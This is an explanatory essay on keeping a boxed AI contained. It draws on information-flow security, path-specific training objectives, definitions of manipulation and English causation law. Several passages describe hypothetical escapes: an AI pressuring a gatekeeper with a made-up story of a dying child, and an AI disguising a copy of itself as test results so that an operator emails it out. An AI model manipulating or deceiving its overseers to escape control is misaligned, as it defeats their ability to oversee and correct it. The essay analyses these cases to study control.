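In a 1982 paper, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference, a way to define the absence of leaks without listing the channels. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on their paper, explains that they distinguish a model, which describes what a system does, from a policy, which sets out its security requirements. The distinction is useful for a boxed AI because the same machine and operator can satisfy one policy and violate another.

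Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates the definition for a machine that receives a sequence of actions, meaning commands, and produces outputs. Each action belongs to a domain, such as the secret side or the public side, and the policy specifies which domains may affect which others. The test for the public side works like this:

1. Run the machine on a sequence of actions, α. Then let the public side do something, such as open a file, and record the output.
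2. Delete from α every action by a domain that may not affect the public side. Call the result purge(α).
3. Run the machine from the beginning on purge(α), let the public side do the same thing, and record the output again.

The machine is secure if, for every possible α and every action by the public side:

output after α = output after purge(α)

This resembles the earlier comparison between W(o) and W(o′), where the baseline is that the secret side did nothing. But the footprint concerns one actual output, whereas noninterference must hold for every sequence of actions the machine could receive.

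Now add a release officer. The policy lets the secret side affect the officer and lets the officer affect the public side, but it doesn't let the secret side affect the public side. Consider this sequence:

- h₁: the secret side saves a report.
- d: the officer approves everything she has received for release.
- h₂: the secret side saves another report.

The public side then opens the released file and finds the first report. The purge deletes h₁ and h₂ and leaves only d. In the second run the officer still approves the release, but there is nothing to release, so the public side finds an empty file. The outputs differ, so the machine fails the test. It would fail the same way with any officer whose approval lets out something the secret side wrote.

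Rushby concludes that such a policy makes sense under this definition only if the domain in the middle consists of two isolated halves, one that receives information from the secret side and one that sends information to the public side. A release officer divided like that could read secrets and publish documents, but could never publish anything she had learned from the secrets. Letting the secret side affect the public side directly would be too weak a rule, because information could then bypass the officer.

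### What happens when the officer types the message herself

The test deletes the secret side's actions but keeps the officer's, which assumes she would have given the same commands anyway. This assumption matters when she writes something herself instead of approving a stored file.

Suppose the secret side reports that a batch of medicine is contaminated. The officer reads the report and types a public notice saying "Recall the batch." Her command remains after the purge and contains the whole text of the notice, so the same notice appears on the public side in both runs. The machine therefore passes, even though she would not have typed the notice without the report.

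The machine fails the test if the release officer presses a button that releases the report, but passes if she reads the report and retypes it word for word. The definition covers only what happens inside the machine, and her reasons for typing are outside it. To count the effect through her, the modeller has to make her part of the machine, with a rule that determines what she types from what she has read. McLean compares several definitions of this kind in *Security Models and Information Flow* and warns that treating causal factors properly in them is "very tricky".

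### Permission to go through the officer

Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory solution. It is called intransitive noninterference because information may pass from the secret side to the officer and from the officer to the public side, but not directly from the secret side to the public side.

The new test keeps a secret action if a chain of permitted effects leads from it, through later actions, to the public side. To find these chains, the tester goes through the sequence backwards and maintains a set of domains, which at first contains only the public side. An action stays if its domain may directly affect some member of the set, and its domain then joins the set. For the sequence h₁, d, h₂, this gives:

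| Action, from last to first | May its domain directly affect a member of the set? | Result | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂: second report saved | No | Deleted | Public side |
| d: officer approves | Yes, the public side | Kept | Public side, officer |
| h₁: first report saved | Yes, the officer | Kept | Public side, officer, secret side |

The old purge leaves d, and the new one leaves h₁, d. The public side may therefore see the first report, but it must not see any trace of the second until the officer acts again.

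Nobody could test every possible sequence of actions, so Rushby proves that it is enough to check single actions against three conditions. A domain's output must depend only on the part of the machine that domain can see. If one domain may not directly affect another, its actions must leave the part the other can see unchanged. When an action changes what a domain can see, the change must depend only on what that domain and the acting domain could see beforehand. Rushby also had a computer check his proof, because earlier attempts to define this kind of security had gone wrong.

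The test ensures that information goes through the officer, but it doesn't govern what she does with it. Rushby gives the example of a device that encrypts the body of each message and sends the address around the encryption unit. His policy requires all traffic to take one of these two routes, and he notes that specifying what the components on them must do is a separate problem. The officer is one such component. A release obtained by argument and a release obtained by manipulation both go through the gatekeeper, so the policy permits both.

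### Things the officer never knew

van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, objects that Rushby's definition can let the public side learn something that no officer knew. His example has two secret domains, each with its own officer, and one public domain that receives what both officers release.

Suppose the two secret domains are a drug company's laboratory and its finance department. The laboratory files a report of contamination, and the finance department files a record that the directors have sold their shares. Each officer releases her own department's document. If the report was filed first, the sale looks like insider dealing. Neither officer can see the other department's files, so they couldn't work out the order even by pooling everything they know. But the intransitive purge keeps both filings and both releases in their original order, so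 a machine that shows the public which document was filed first passes the test.

Van der Meyden's repair calculates the most that each participant may know. At the start, nobody knows anything about what the others have done. When a participant acts, every participant the policy allows it to affect may learn that the action happened and everything the actor was allowed to know at that moment. The machine is secure if any two histories that leave a participant with the same permitted knowledge also look the same to that participant. He calls this TA-security.

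In the drug company, one officer is allowed to know only that the laboratory filed its report, and the other only that the finance department filed its record. The public side is allowed to know only what each officer could pass on. That is the same whichever document came first, so the machine must hide the order from the public side.

Eggert and van der Meyden (2016) report in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* that Rushby's method of checking single actions matches this stricter definition exactly. Every machine that passes his check is TA-secure, and the method can prove every TA-secure machine secure. Engineers who had used it were therefore already meeting a stricter standard than the one Rushby defined.

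TA-security still allows an officer to pass on something she was permitted to read but didn't. Van der Meyden gives the example of forwarding an email attachment without opening it, and considers this undesirable for a release officer. His stricter alternative, TO-security, lets her pass on only what she has observed. A system that shows her one file but releases ten on her approval can be TA-secure but isn't TO-secure.

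This stricter rule seems closest to what people expect of human approval, but is also the hardest to verify. In *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues show that a computer can check plain noninterference, Rushby's version and TA-security reasonably efficiently. But TO-security is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer for every machine, even though each machine has only finitely many states.

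A person can also observe a file without understanding it. The gatekeeper who released nanobots in the role-play game could have studied the entire blueprint and missed a hidden flaw, and TO-security would still permit the release.

### Who controls the release

These definitions cover where information goes, but an officer can also release the wrong thing because somebody influenced her. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a condition to address this danger. Declassification, the deliberate release of secret information, is robust if an attacker cannot affect what the system releases or whether it releases anything.

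In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic apply the idea to computer programs. One of their example programs copies a secret z to a public place if x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases a secret, and one who can replace z with a different secret controls which secret it releases. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust, even though the program reveals a secret on purpose.

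Their formal definition compares attacks. Write M₁ and M₂ for two possible contents of the computer's memory, and a and a′ for two things the attacker might do. The program is robust if the following holds for every choice of these four:

if the attacker can't tell M₁ from M₂ by doing a, then he can't tell them apart by doing a′

(The full definition also deals with programs that never finish.) Since a can be "just watch", an attacker who interferes learns nothing he couldn't have learned by watching.

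To enforce this, Myers and colleagues label all data as trusted or untrusted. Data is untrusted if the attacker may have affected it. A program may declassify only trusted data, and only at a point that it reached without relying on untrusted data. They prove that every program that follows their rules is robust.

The secret side of a classified system normally cooperates with the release officer, and the attacker is someone else. In an AI box, the possible attacker writes the text that the officer must judge. The condition was designed for the release of secrets, but it extends naturally to anything an operator might do because of what she reads. If the recall of the medicine is treated as the release and the AI as the attacker, the condition requires that the AI be unable to affect whether the recall happens.

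In the earlier example, the chance of a recall is 90% if the AI answers "contaminated" and 2% if it answers "clean". The condition requires these two figures to be equal, but then the operator would gain nothing by asking. The condition fails whenever the advice is useful for her decision, so it fails for honest advice as well as for manipulation.

### Allowing some influence explicitly

Myers and colleagues found the strict condition too restrictive for ordinary software as well. They added an operation called endorsement, which lets the programmer allow the program to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. The resulting property, qualified robustness, gives untrusted data limited influence over what the system releases.

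An officer in a classified system approves a document by lowering its level of secrecy. An operator who acts on an AI's answer raises the level of trust in it, which is closer to endorsement. Endorsement changes only the answer's trust label, so it is not evidence that the answer is true.

Its advantage is that designers have to decide which actions the AI's text may influence. They might allow it to influence recalls of medicine but nothing else, including the decision to open the box. The four test scenarios then come out like this, with the operator modelled as part of the machine for the plain version:

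| Scenario | Plain noninterference | Flow allowed through the operator | Influence allowed on recalls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested answer | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Argued release | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Manipulated release | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Silent AI | Forbidden if a message would have kept the factory open | Allowed | Forbidden if a message would have kept the factory open |

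The silent AI is a violation in two columns because these definitions cover everything the AI could have written. If a reassuring message would have kept the factory open, the AI can affect the shutdown by choosing whether to send one. If the operator would have shut the factory whatever the AI wrote, just because the AI was running, the shutdown is not a violation under these definitions. They cover the differences between the AI's possible behaviours, but not the difference between building the AI and never building it.

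The last column, like the role-play protocol, distinguishes the requested answer from the manipulated release only by what the operator decides. By that standard, an AI that invented a story to get a harmless batch recalled would be within the rules, while a gatekeeper who had checked an argument for opening the box and found it sound would still have to ignore it.

It is also doubtful whether a person can follow such a rule. Under the rules of Myers and colleagues, if untrusted data determines which part of a program runs, that part cannot declassify anything. A gatekeeper's beliefs have no labels, and after months of reading an AI's excellent medical advice, she may find it hard to disregard that advice when deciding whether to release the AI. Taken strictly, the rule would give that decision to someone who has never read the AI's messages or discussed them with anyone who has.

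### Software agents that ask for approval

The same definitions apply to a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as answering email or paying bills. If the agent needs its user's approval before it acts, the user becomes a release officer.

Suppose an agent reads an email from a supplier and asks its user to approve a payment. The user's original instructions are trusted, but the email is not, because anyone could have written it. If the amount and the account number both come from the email, the user endorses both by clicking "yes". A more careful design would take the account number from the user's own records and ask her to endorse only the amount. The email could then influence the amount but not who receives it.

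Users also grant and withdraw permissions over time. Eggert and van der Meyden extend TA-security to changing policies and find that such a policy can be interpreted in two ways, starting either from the information flows it permits or from those it prohibits. The two interpretations are equivalent for a fixed policy but can conflict for a changing one. Eggert and van der Meyden prove that they agree exactly when the policy meets a condition they call locality, which concerns what each participant knows about the policy in force. A user who withdraws a permission therefore can't assume that the change means the same thing to every program involved.

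The difference between TA-security and TO-security matters here too. If the user sees a one-line summary and her approval sends a twenty-page document, she has released at least nineteen pages that she never observed. An officer in a classified system can read the document itself, but an agent's user may have only a description that the agent wrote. Experiments are needed to find out how often people approve such requests.

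## Objectives that ignore chosen routes through a person

A message can change what its reader does by giving her evidence or by frightening her. The security definitions for classified systems can't distinguish the two, because they treat her as a single point that information passes through. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method that might distinguish them. The designers choose some causal routes, and the AI earns no reward for any effect it has through those routes.

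### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends articles and earns a reward for each click. It can get more clicks by making readers' tastes more predictable. The designers could penalise harmful changes in taste, but they would first have to write down which tastes are desirable. Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the system no incentive to change tastes in any direction.

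They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to rank them. Other things are delicate for legal or institutional reasons. For instance, deliberately moving a market price may be illegal, and judges may be expected to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

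The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also marks the AI's decisions and rewards. It contains these routes:

action → ordinary state → reward

action → delicate state → reward

The ordinary and delicate states can also affect each other from one step to the next. Like Cohen's design, Farquhar and colleagues' remedy cuts the route that gives the AI its incentive. It deletes the arrows that lead into the delicate state from the AI's actions and from the ordinary state, but keeps the arrows that lead out, so readers' tastes still affect their clicks. The arrows are deleted only in the model that scores the AI, and real readers still react to what they read.

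### The formula and the ice cream

Let U(a, z) be the total reward if the AI takes action a while the delicate state has the value z. Let Z(a) be the value that the delicate state would take after action a, and let ā be a baseline action, such as sending nothing. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of:

U(a, Z(a))

A path-specific objective replaces this with:

U(a, Z(ā))

The action affects the ordinary state as usual, but the delicate state develops as if the AI had taken the baseline action. Subtracting U(ā, Z(ā)) gives the path-specific effect, which is the part of the difference that comes through the permitted routes. The subtracted term is the same for every action, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best.

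Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a machine whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too long and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific learner calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever it did. Pushing therefore doesn't raise the calculated reward, so the learner takes the long path and earns 1.

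If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific learner detects this and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, because the learner can adapt to a change without having an incentive to cause it.

The same flexibility could be dangerous with a gatekeeper. In the manipulated release described earlier, the gatekeeper is already grieving when the AI invents its story. If the designers mark her grief as delicate, the AI has no incentive to deepen it, but it can still notice it and write a story that works because she is grieving. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, and an AI can exploit a vulnerability without changing it. To exclude the story, the designers would have to mark as delicate whatever the story changes in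 her, such as what she feels while she is deciding.

### A gatekeeper who receives evidence and pressure

Some invented figures show what happens when a message uses two routes at once. Suppose an AI can send a gatekeeper evidence that releasing it is safe, in the form of test results she can check. It can also put pressure on her with a made-up story about a child who will die unless she acts tonight. The graph is:

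message → her assessment of the evidence → release

message → the pressure she feels → release

| What the message contains | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| No message | 0.02 |
| Evidence only | 0.10 |
| Pressure only | 0.40 |
| Evidence and pressure | 0.55 |

The total effect of the full message is 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53. The evidence adds 0.08 with pressure held at baseline, and the pressure adds 0.38 with evidence held at baseline. These sum to 0.46. The remaining 0.07 appears only when the gatekeeper receives both, perhaps because the test results give her a respectable reason to do what the story has already made her want to do. *Inter-Agent Influence* similarly suggests that threats may work better alongside a justification that helps the target rationalise giving in.

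A definition of the footprint that would count manipulation but not information is hard to apply here, because the 0.07 depends on both the pressure and the evidence. The effect of the pressure is 0.38 by itself and 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 on a gatekeeper who also has the evidence. The corresponding figures for the evidence are 0.08 and 0.15. The smaller figures leave out the 0.07, and the larger ones count it twice. Splitting it equally gives 0.415 for pressure and 0.115 for evidence, which add up to 0.53, but nothing about the gatekeeper makes an equal split correct.

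The figure of 0.45 seems more useful to her keepers, because they would have wanted the AI to send the evidence without the story. As with the recalls, it also sets a minimum. At least 45 of every 55 releases that follow the full message depended on the pressure, although nobody can tell which ones.

A definition like this excludes the recall of contaminated medicine from the footprint but includes the manipulated release. Unlike the role-play protocol, it distinguishes them by how the AI influenced the person, not by what she decided. But it also excludes the argued release, so an AI that got out by sound argument could be operating outside the box with an empty footprint.

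With the same figures, suppose release is worth 1 to the AI and staying inside is worth 0. An ordinary learner sends both evidence and pressure, for an expected reward of 0.55. If the designers instead calculate the training reward with pressure held at baseline, the full message earns 0.10, the same as evidence alone. Adding the story then doesn't change the AI's reward, but if the AI includes it, the real gatekeeper still opens the box 55% of the time.

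The AI also keeps its incentive to persuade people to release it. To remove that incentive too, the designers could mark the release as delicate and calculate every reward as if the AI's message had not changed the chance of release. The AI could still earn rewards for good advice about medicine.

### What happens when every route is off limits

The cautious choice would be an objective that ignores every effect that passes through the person. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tried this in two small games.

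In one game, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The player defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak player earns 2 by defending, because the opponent takes it for a strong one, but only 1 by retreating, because the opponent then attacks. Ordinary training therefore teaches it to bluff. Sahbane and colleagues then removed the route through the opponent's decision from the objective. This left only the reward for the suitable action, and the weak player learned to retreat.

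In the other game, the player knows a number that someone else must guess, and it earns a reward when the guess is right. In one round out of ten, it can earn more by causing a particular wrong guess. Removing the route through the guesser stops the deception, but it also removes every reward, so the player learns nothing and the guesser gets no information. An oracle that only advises people would have the same problem.

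Sahbane and colleagues did better with a method called shielding, which checks each candidate strategy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. The shielded player learned to be honest and useful in both games. However, the check has to cover every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games, and training has to start from a strategy already known to be safe. Shielding also needs a definition of deception, and theirs requires that the target has a false belief, that the player doesn't share it, and that the player intentionally causes the target's decision.

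### Which routes are manipulative?

Designers who want to block manipulation but allow information face a similar problem in defining manipulation. One common answer is that manipulation is hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their account, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

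Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that guilt trips are a difficulty for this view, because the target may know exactly what the other person is doing. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers can recognise the tactic and still be swayed by it. He also objects that the definition shifts responsibility to victims. If exposing an influence stops it from being manipulation, the obvious remedy is to train people to notice it, even though restraining the manipulator might be better.

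Another answer is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Klenk replies that people constantly accept what a credible source tells them without working it out for themselves, and this isn't usually manipulation. An operator who recalls a batch of medicine because a reliable AI called it contaminated is trusting a source in much the same way. Klenk adds that charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason.

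El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to change what people do, believe or prefer by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. They call it rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. But El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while shaming a client about his body, a mix of evidence and pressure that the gatekeeper also receives.

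*Causal Persuasion* (2026) gives a mathematical model of how true statements can mislead. In this model, a sender who can disclose only truthful data can still deceive a sophisticated receiver by presenting a correlation as cause and effect when both things have a common cause. For example, an AI might truthfully report that laboratories that released their AIs had fewer accidents, without mentioning that those laboratories also had better engineers. This misleading message would travel along the evidence route, which the designers had left open. However, the sender can't convince a sophisticated receiver that two things are causally unrelated if one affects the other.

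Some philosophers define manipulation by the manipulator's intention to trick someone. This definition fits a fraudster who uses an AI to write emails, but it is less clear whose intention matters when the AI acts by itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for the intention, including the designers' aims, the user's aims, the product's purpose and the foreseeable effects. These could conflict for a boxed AI, since its designers want it to stay inside while its objective may reward getting out.

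Sahbane and colleagues test for intent by looking at behaviour, so they don't need to read the AI's mind. Roughly, an AI intends an outcome if it would be content to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. If the AI would drop its story about the dying child once the gatekeeper was certain to open the box, it was telling the story to get her to open it.

Klenk's own proposal is that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the choice of method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it can apply to a recommender system that picks whatever holds attention, even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. It also seems to apply to an AI that gives a gatekeeper a sound argument only because sound arguments work on her. El-Sayed and colleagues would call the same message rational persuasion, because their definition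 depends on the message's content and likely effect on her. Klenk's depends on why the AI chose the message, so a program that scans messages for manipulation couldn't apply it from the wording alone. As he notes, "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary remark.

Harm is no easier to use as the dividing line. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes process harm, which every attempt at manipulation causes by undermining a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt changes her belief or behaviour to her disadvantage. A gatekeeper who sees through the AI's story and keeps the box closed suffers process harm, although the AI has changed little outside the box except her state of mind. Honest persuasion can also cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal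 containing an ingredient the child is allergic to.

Because manipulation is hard to distinguish from other influence, some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would rule out a system that chooses maths exercises for students, since its purpose is to change what the students believe, and the students may have asked it to.

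### Choosing the baseline is also a value judgment

Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice, but they can reasonably reply that other methods demand more. A designer who uses a path-specific objective has to decide whether a gatekeeper's feelings are off limits, but not what the gatekeeper ought to feel.

The designer still needs a baseline for those feelings, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set one:

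- Work out how the delicate state would develop if the AI followed some trusted default policy.
- Use a rule for how the state tends to change naturally.
- Freeze the state at its present value.

They consider the default policy the most principled choice where designers can simulate it well enough. Carroll and colleagues argue that such baselines contain hidden value judgments. Readers might become more polarised without the recommender system, and that outcome isn't obviously the right standard. The meaning of "without" is also unclear, since the alternative could be random articles, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. For the gatekeeper, the baseline could be how she would feel if she received no message, or if a worried human colleague told her the same facts. With the colleague as the baseline, less of the pressure she feels would count as the AI's effect, because the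 colleague would have caused some of it too.

### When the same sentence informs and frightens

The evidence and the invented story were separate parts of the gatekeeper's message, so researchers could estimate all four chances of release by randomly assigning one of the four versions to each of many volunteers. Real messages often can't be separated this way. If an AI truthfully tells an operator that a batch of medicine will kill 400 people, her fear comes from understanding the evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues note that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, so removing her fear might make her decision worse.

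Her understanding of the sentence lies on both routes:

message → understanding → assessment of the evidence → decision

message → understanding → fear → decision

Holding only the operator's fear at baseline requires an operator who has understood the sentence when she assesses the evidence but feels as if she had never read it, and no experimenter can produce such a person. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step, because one variable can lie on both a permitted and an ignored route. They also concede that states such as beliefs are hard to observe, and that it is unclear how to divide a real situation into variables. Carroll and colleagues raised the same difficulty about separating beliefs from preferences.

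They answer that designers can calculate the effects in a simulation if they make further assumptions, and that even a poor estimate removes the incentive. If training holds the operator's fear at some level that doesn't depend on what the AI writes, the AI gains nothing by raising her real fear, even if the designers chose the wrong level. This is a good reply for training, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use path-specific effects to define a footprint, because they need the size of the effect, and a wrong baseline gives the wrong size.

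### Effects along the ignored route

Removing an incentive doesn't stop the effect, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each click earned a reward and made that type of user more likely to come back, and users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The researchers marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random.

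Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require what they call stability. A delicate state is stable if unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already face many influences and can think critically about them. They don't claim to know how to prove stability, and they describe a case in which it fails. The content that most interests a reader, given what he already believes, may also radicalise him.

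A gatekeeper who reads one AI's messages every day, with nobody arguing the other side, is less protected by competing influences. Suppose the AI rewrites its real test results in a more vivid style. This raises the chance of release through the evidence route from 0.10 to 0.12, and also happens to put as much pressure on her as the invented story did. Because its objective holds pressure at baseline, the AI prefers the vivid version for the extra 0.02. Her actual chance of opening the box rises to 0.55 or more, even though every statement in the report is true and the AI had no incentive to frighten her.

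## Legal cases on harm that passes through another person's choice

An objective that ignores pressure but rewards evidence still lets an AI argue its way out of the box, and it is unclear whether the release would then be the AI's doing or the gatekeeper's. Courts face a similar question when one person's act leads to harm only because someone else then made a choice. In English law, the second person's free, deliberate and informed choice can end the first person's causal responsibility. Lawyers call such a choice a voluntary intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*.

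### A prepared syringe

The leading case is R v Kennedy (No 2), decided in 2007 by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. A man told Simon Kennedy that he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy warned him to be careful not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), the man injected himself, returned the empty syringe, then appeared to stop breathing and died.

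A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2005. According to *R v Simon Kennedy* (2005), a case note from LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, the court reasoned that if Kennedy handed over the heroin for immediate injection, a jury could find that both men had taken part in the single activity of administering the drug.

The House of Lords disagreed and quashed the conviction because Kennedy had neither administered the heroin nor caused the other man to take it. The Court of Appeal had asked when a jury may convict a supplier of manslaughter if the user freely injects himself and dies. The Lords answered that a jury may never do so when the user is a fully informed and responsible adult.

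Without the syringe, the man would not have injected that dose, so the death belongs to the footprint of Kennedy's act under the simple definition. The Lords decided that this dependence wasn't enough to make him responsible for the death. (Supplying heroin was still a crime.)

### Why a free choice breaks the chain

The Lords took the principle partly from *Causation in the Law*, a book by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, first published in 1959. In one of its examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze spreads the flames, he caused the forest fire. But suppose the flames are about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire, even though the fire would not have happened without the cigarette.

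The breeze and the petrol are both necessary for the fire to spread, but the stranger chose to pour the petrol, knowing what it would do. Hart and Honoré's conditions exclude people who are coerced, deceived about what they are doing, or too young or ill to understand it. When such a person does the final act, whoever started the chain of events can still be responsible.

Hart and Honoré also describe a different way of influencing people, by giving them reasons. Someone who persuades a friend to sell her house contributes to the sale, but not in the way a match contributes to a fire, because the friend has to understand the reason and decide to act on it. A boxed AI influences its operator mostly in this way.

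The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams concluded that only the last person to make a free choice, along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) calls this the autonomy doctrine. On this view, an AI that gives a competent gatekeeper true information and a good argument hasn't caused the release.

### Innocent agents

In R v Michael (1840), Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby, who was in the care of a nurse. She gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and told her it was medicine for the child. The nurse decided the baby didn't need medicine and put the bottle aside. A few days later, the nurse's own five-year-old gave the baby a fatal dose. The court upheld Michael's conviction for murder.

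If the nurse had given the dose herself, she would have been an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out another person's crime without knowing it. The five-year-old was too young to understand what the bottle contained. Neither made a free, deliberate and informed choice to poison the baby, so neither broke the chain of causation.

Michael hadn't planned for a child to give the poison, but she was trying to cause the death that occurred. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends holding people responsible in such cases. Courts normally require a harm to be foreseeable because it would be unfair to blame someone for bad luck. But someone who is trying to cause the harm already has every reason not to act and doesn't need that protection.

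An AI could use an operator in the same way. Suppose it gives her a file containing a copy of itself, tells her the file contains test results, and asks her to email it to a colleague. She sends the email freely but doesn't know she is releasing the AI. The innocent-agent rule would attribute the release to the AI, but the AI-box protocol would not count it as a win because the gatekeeper never knowingly decided to let the AI out.

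### When persuading someone is a wrong in itself

A person who persuades someone else to do wrong can be liable even if the other person chose freely. In Lumley v Gye (1853), the singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre, and Lumley accused a rival manager, Frederick Gye, of persuading her to break the agreement. The court held that Lumley could sue Gye, even though Wagner had made her own decision.

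Criminal law has similar rules for people who encourage or help an offender. Williams thought these rules were necessary because the offender's free choice breaks the causal chain. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes the rules, on his view, as a bridge across that gap that only certain kinds of influence, such as aiding or counselling, can cross.

A person can normally be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime. A gatekeeper with the authority to open the box may commit no crime by opening it, in which case the AI could not be an accomplice. When the British Parliament decriminalised suicide in 1961, it dealt with a similar gap by making it a separate offence to help or encourage someone to take their own life. The designers of a box could likewise forbid the AI to argue for its release, whether or not the gatekeeper's choice would break the chain of causation. This resembles the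 security rule that lets an AI's text influence recalls of medicine but not the decision to open the box.

### Foreseeable reactions

Courts have often used a different test for victims who react to an attack. In Roberts, a woman was injured when she jumped from a moving car to escape a man's sexual advances. The court considered whether her reaction was foreseeable or so "daft" that he should not be held responsible for it. In Blaue, a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died, and the court still held her attacker responsible. She had considered her decision carefully, so it looks more like a free and informed choice than the heroin user's.

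In negligence law, another person's conduct may break the chain of causation if it is deliberate or so unreasonable that it eclipses the original negligence, according to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a public guide to Hong Kong law.

The two tests support opposite conclusions in the English case *Wallace, R v*. A woman threw sulphuric acid over Mark van Dongen, her former partner, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain that his doctors could not relieve. He later asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is lawful, and doctors there gave him a lethal injection.

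The trial judge ruled that van Dongen's request and the doctors' decision were free and voluntary acts that broke the chain of causation, so the jury could not consider murder. The Court of Appeal overturned this ruling and said the jury should decide whether, at the time of the attack, it was reasonably foreseeable that he would take his own life because of his injuries. As *Novus Actus and Beyond* recounts, the jury still didn't convict the defendant of murder. English juries don't explain their verdicts, so this one gives little guidance about which test is better.

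The tests also give different results in Kennedy. A fatal overdose is a foreseeable result of giving someone a syringe of heroin, so a court that looked only at foreseeability could have upheld the conviction. The legal scholar Cherkassky finds a "particularly inconsistent" application of causation across Kennedy and two other cases.

The foreseeability test brings back half of the original dilemma for a boxed AI. If an operator hears that a batch of medicine is contaminated and recalls it, her recall is foreseeable, so it would count as part of the AI's footprint, along with every release the AI could have predicted.

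### Whether a hidden intention makes a choice uninformed

Hart and Honoré's test depends heavily on what "informed" means. In 2026 the UK's highest court issued a ruling on this that matters for an AI with hidden aims. Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old university lecturer, died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a sedative. Benjamin Field had pretended to love him in order to inherit under his will, and later admitted fraud. The prosecution alleged that Field had also given Farquhar whisky, intending him to die.

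According to the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the trial judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the drink could count as a cause of death unless Farquhar knew that it was "intended to cause his death". The Justice Gap's *Ben Field granted retrial for Maids Moreton murder conviction* reports that the defence had argued that a deception could make Field a murderer only if it concerned the nature of the act, not his intention. The jury convicted Field in 2019.

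When the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, it compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer. A false friend encourages the swimmer to go out to sea and promises to rescue him if he gets into trouble, but doesn't intend to do it. The swimmer's choice is uninformed because the friend's real intention makes the swim more dangerous than he thinks. *Novus Actus and Beyond* accepts this reasoning about the swimmer but objects that the comparison doesn't fit the whisky, since expecting to be rescued isn't usually why people drink with friends.

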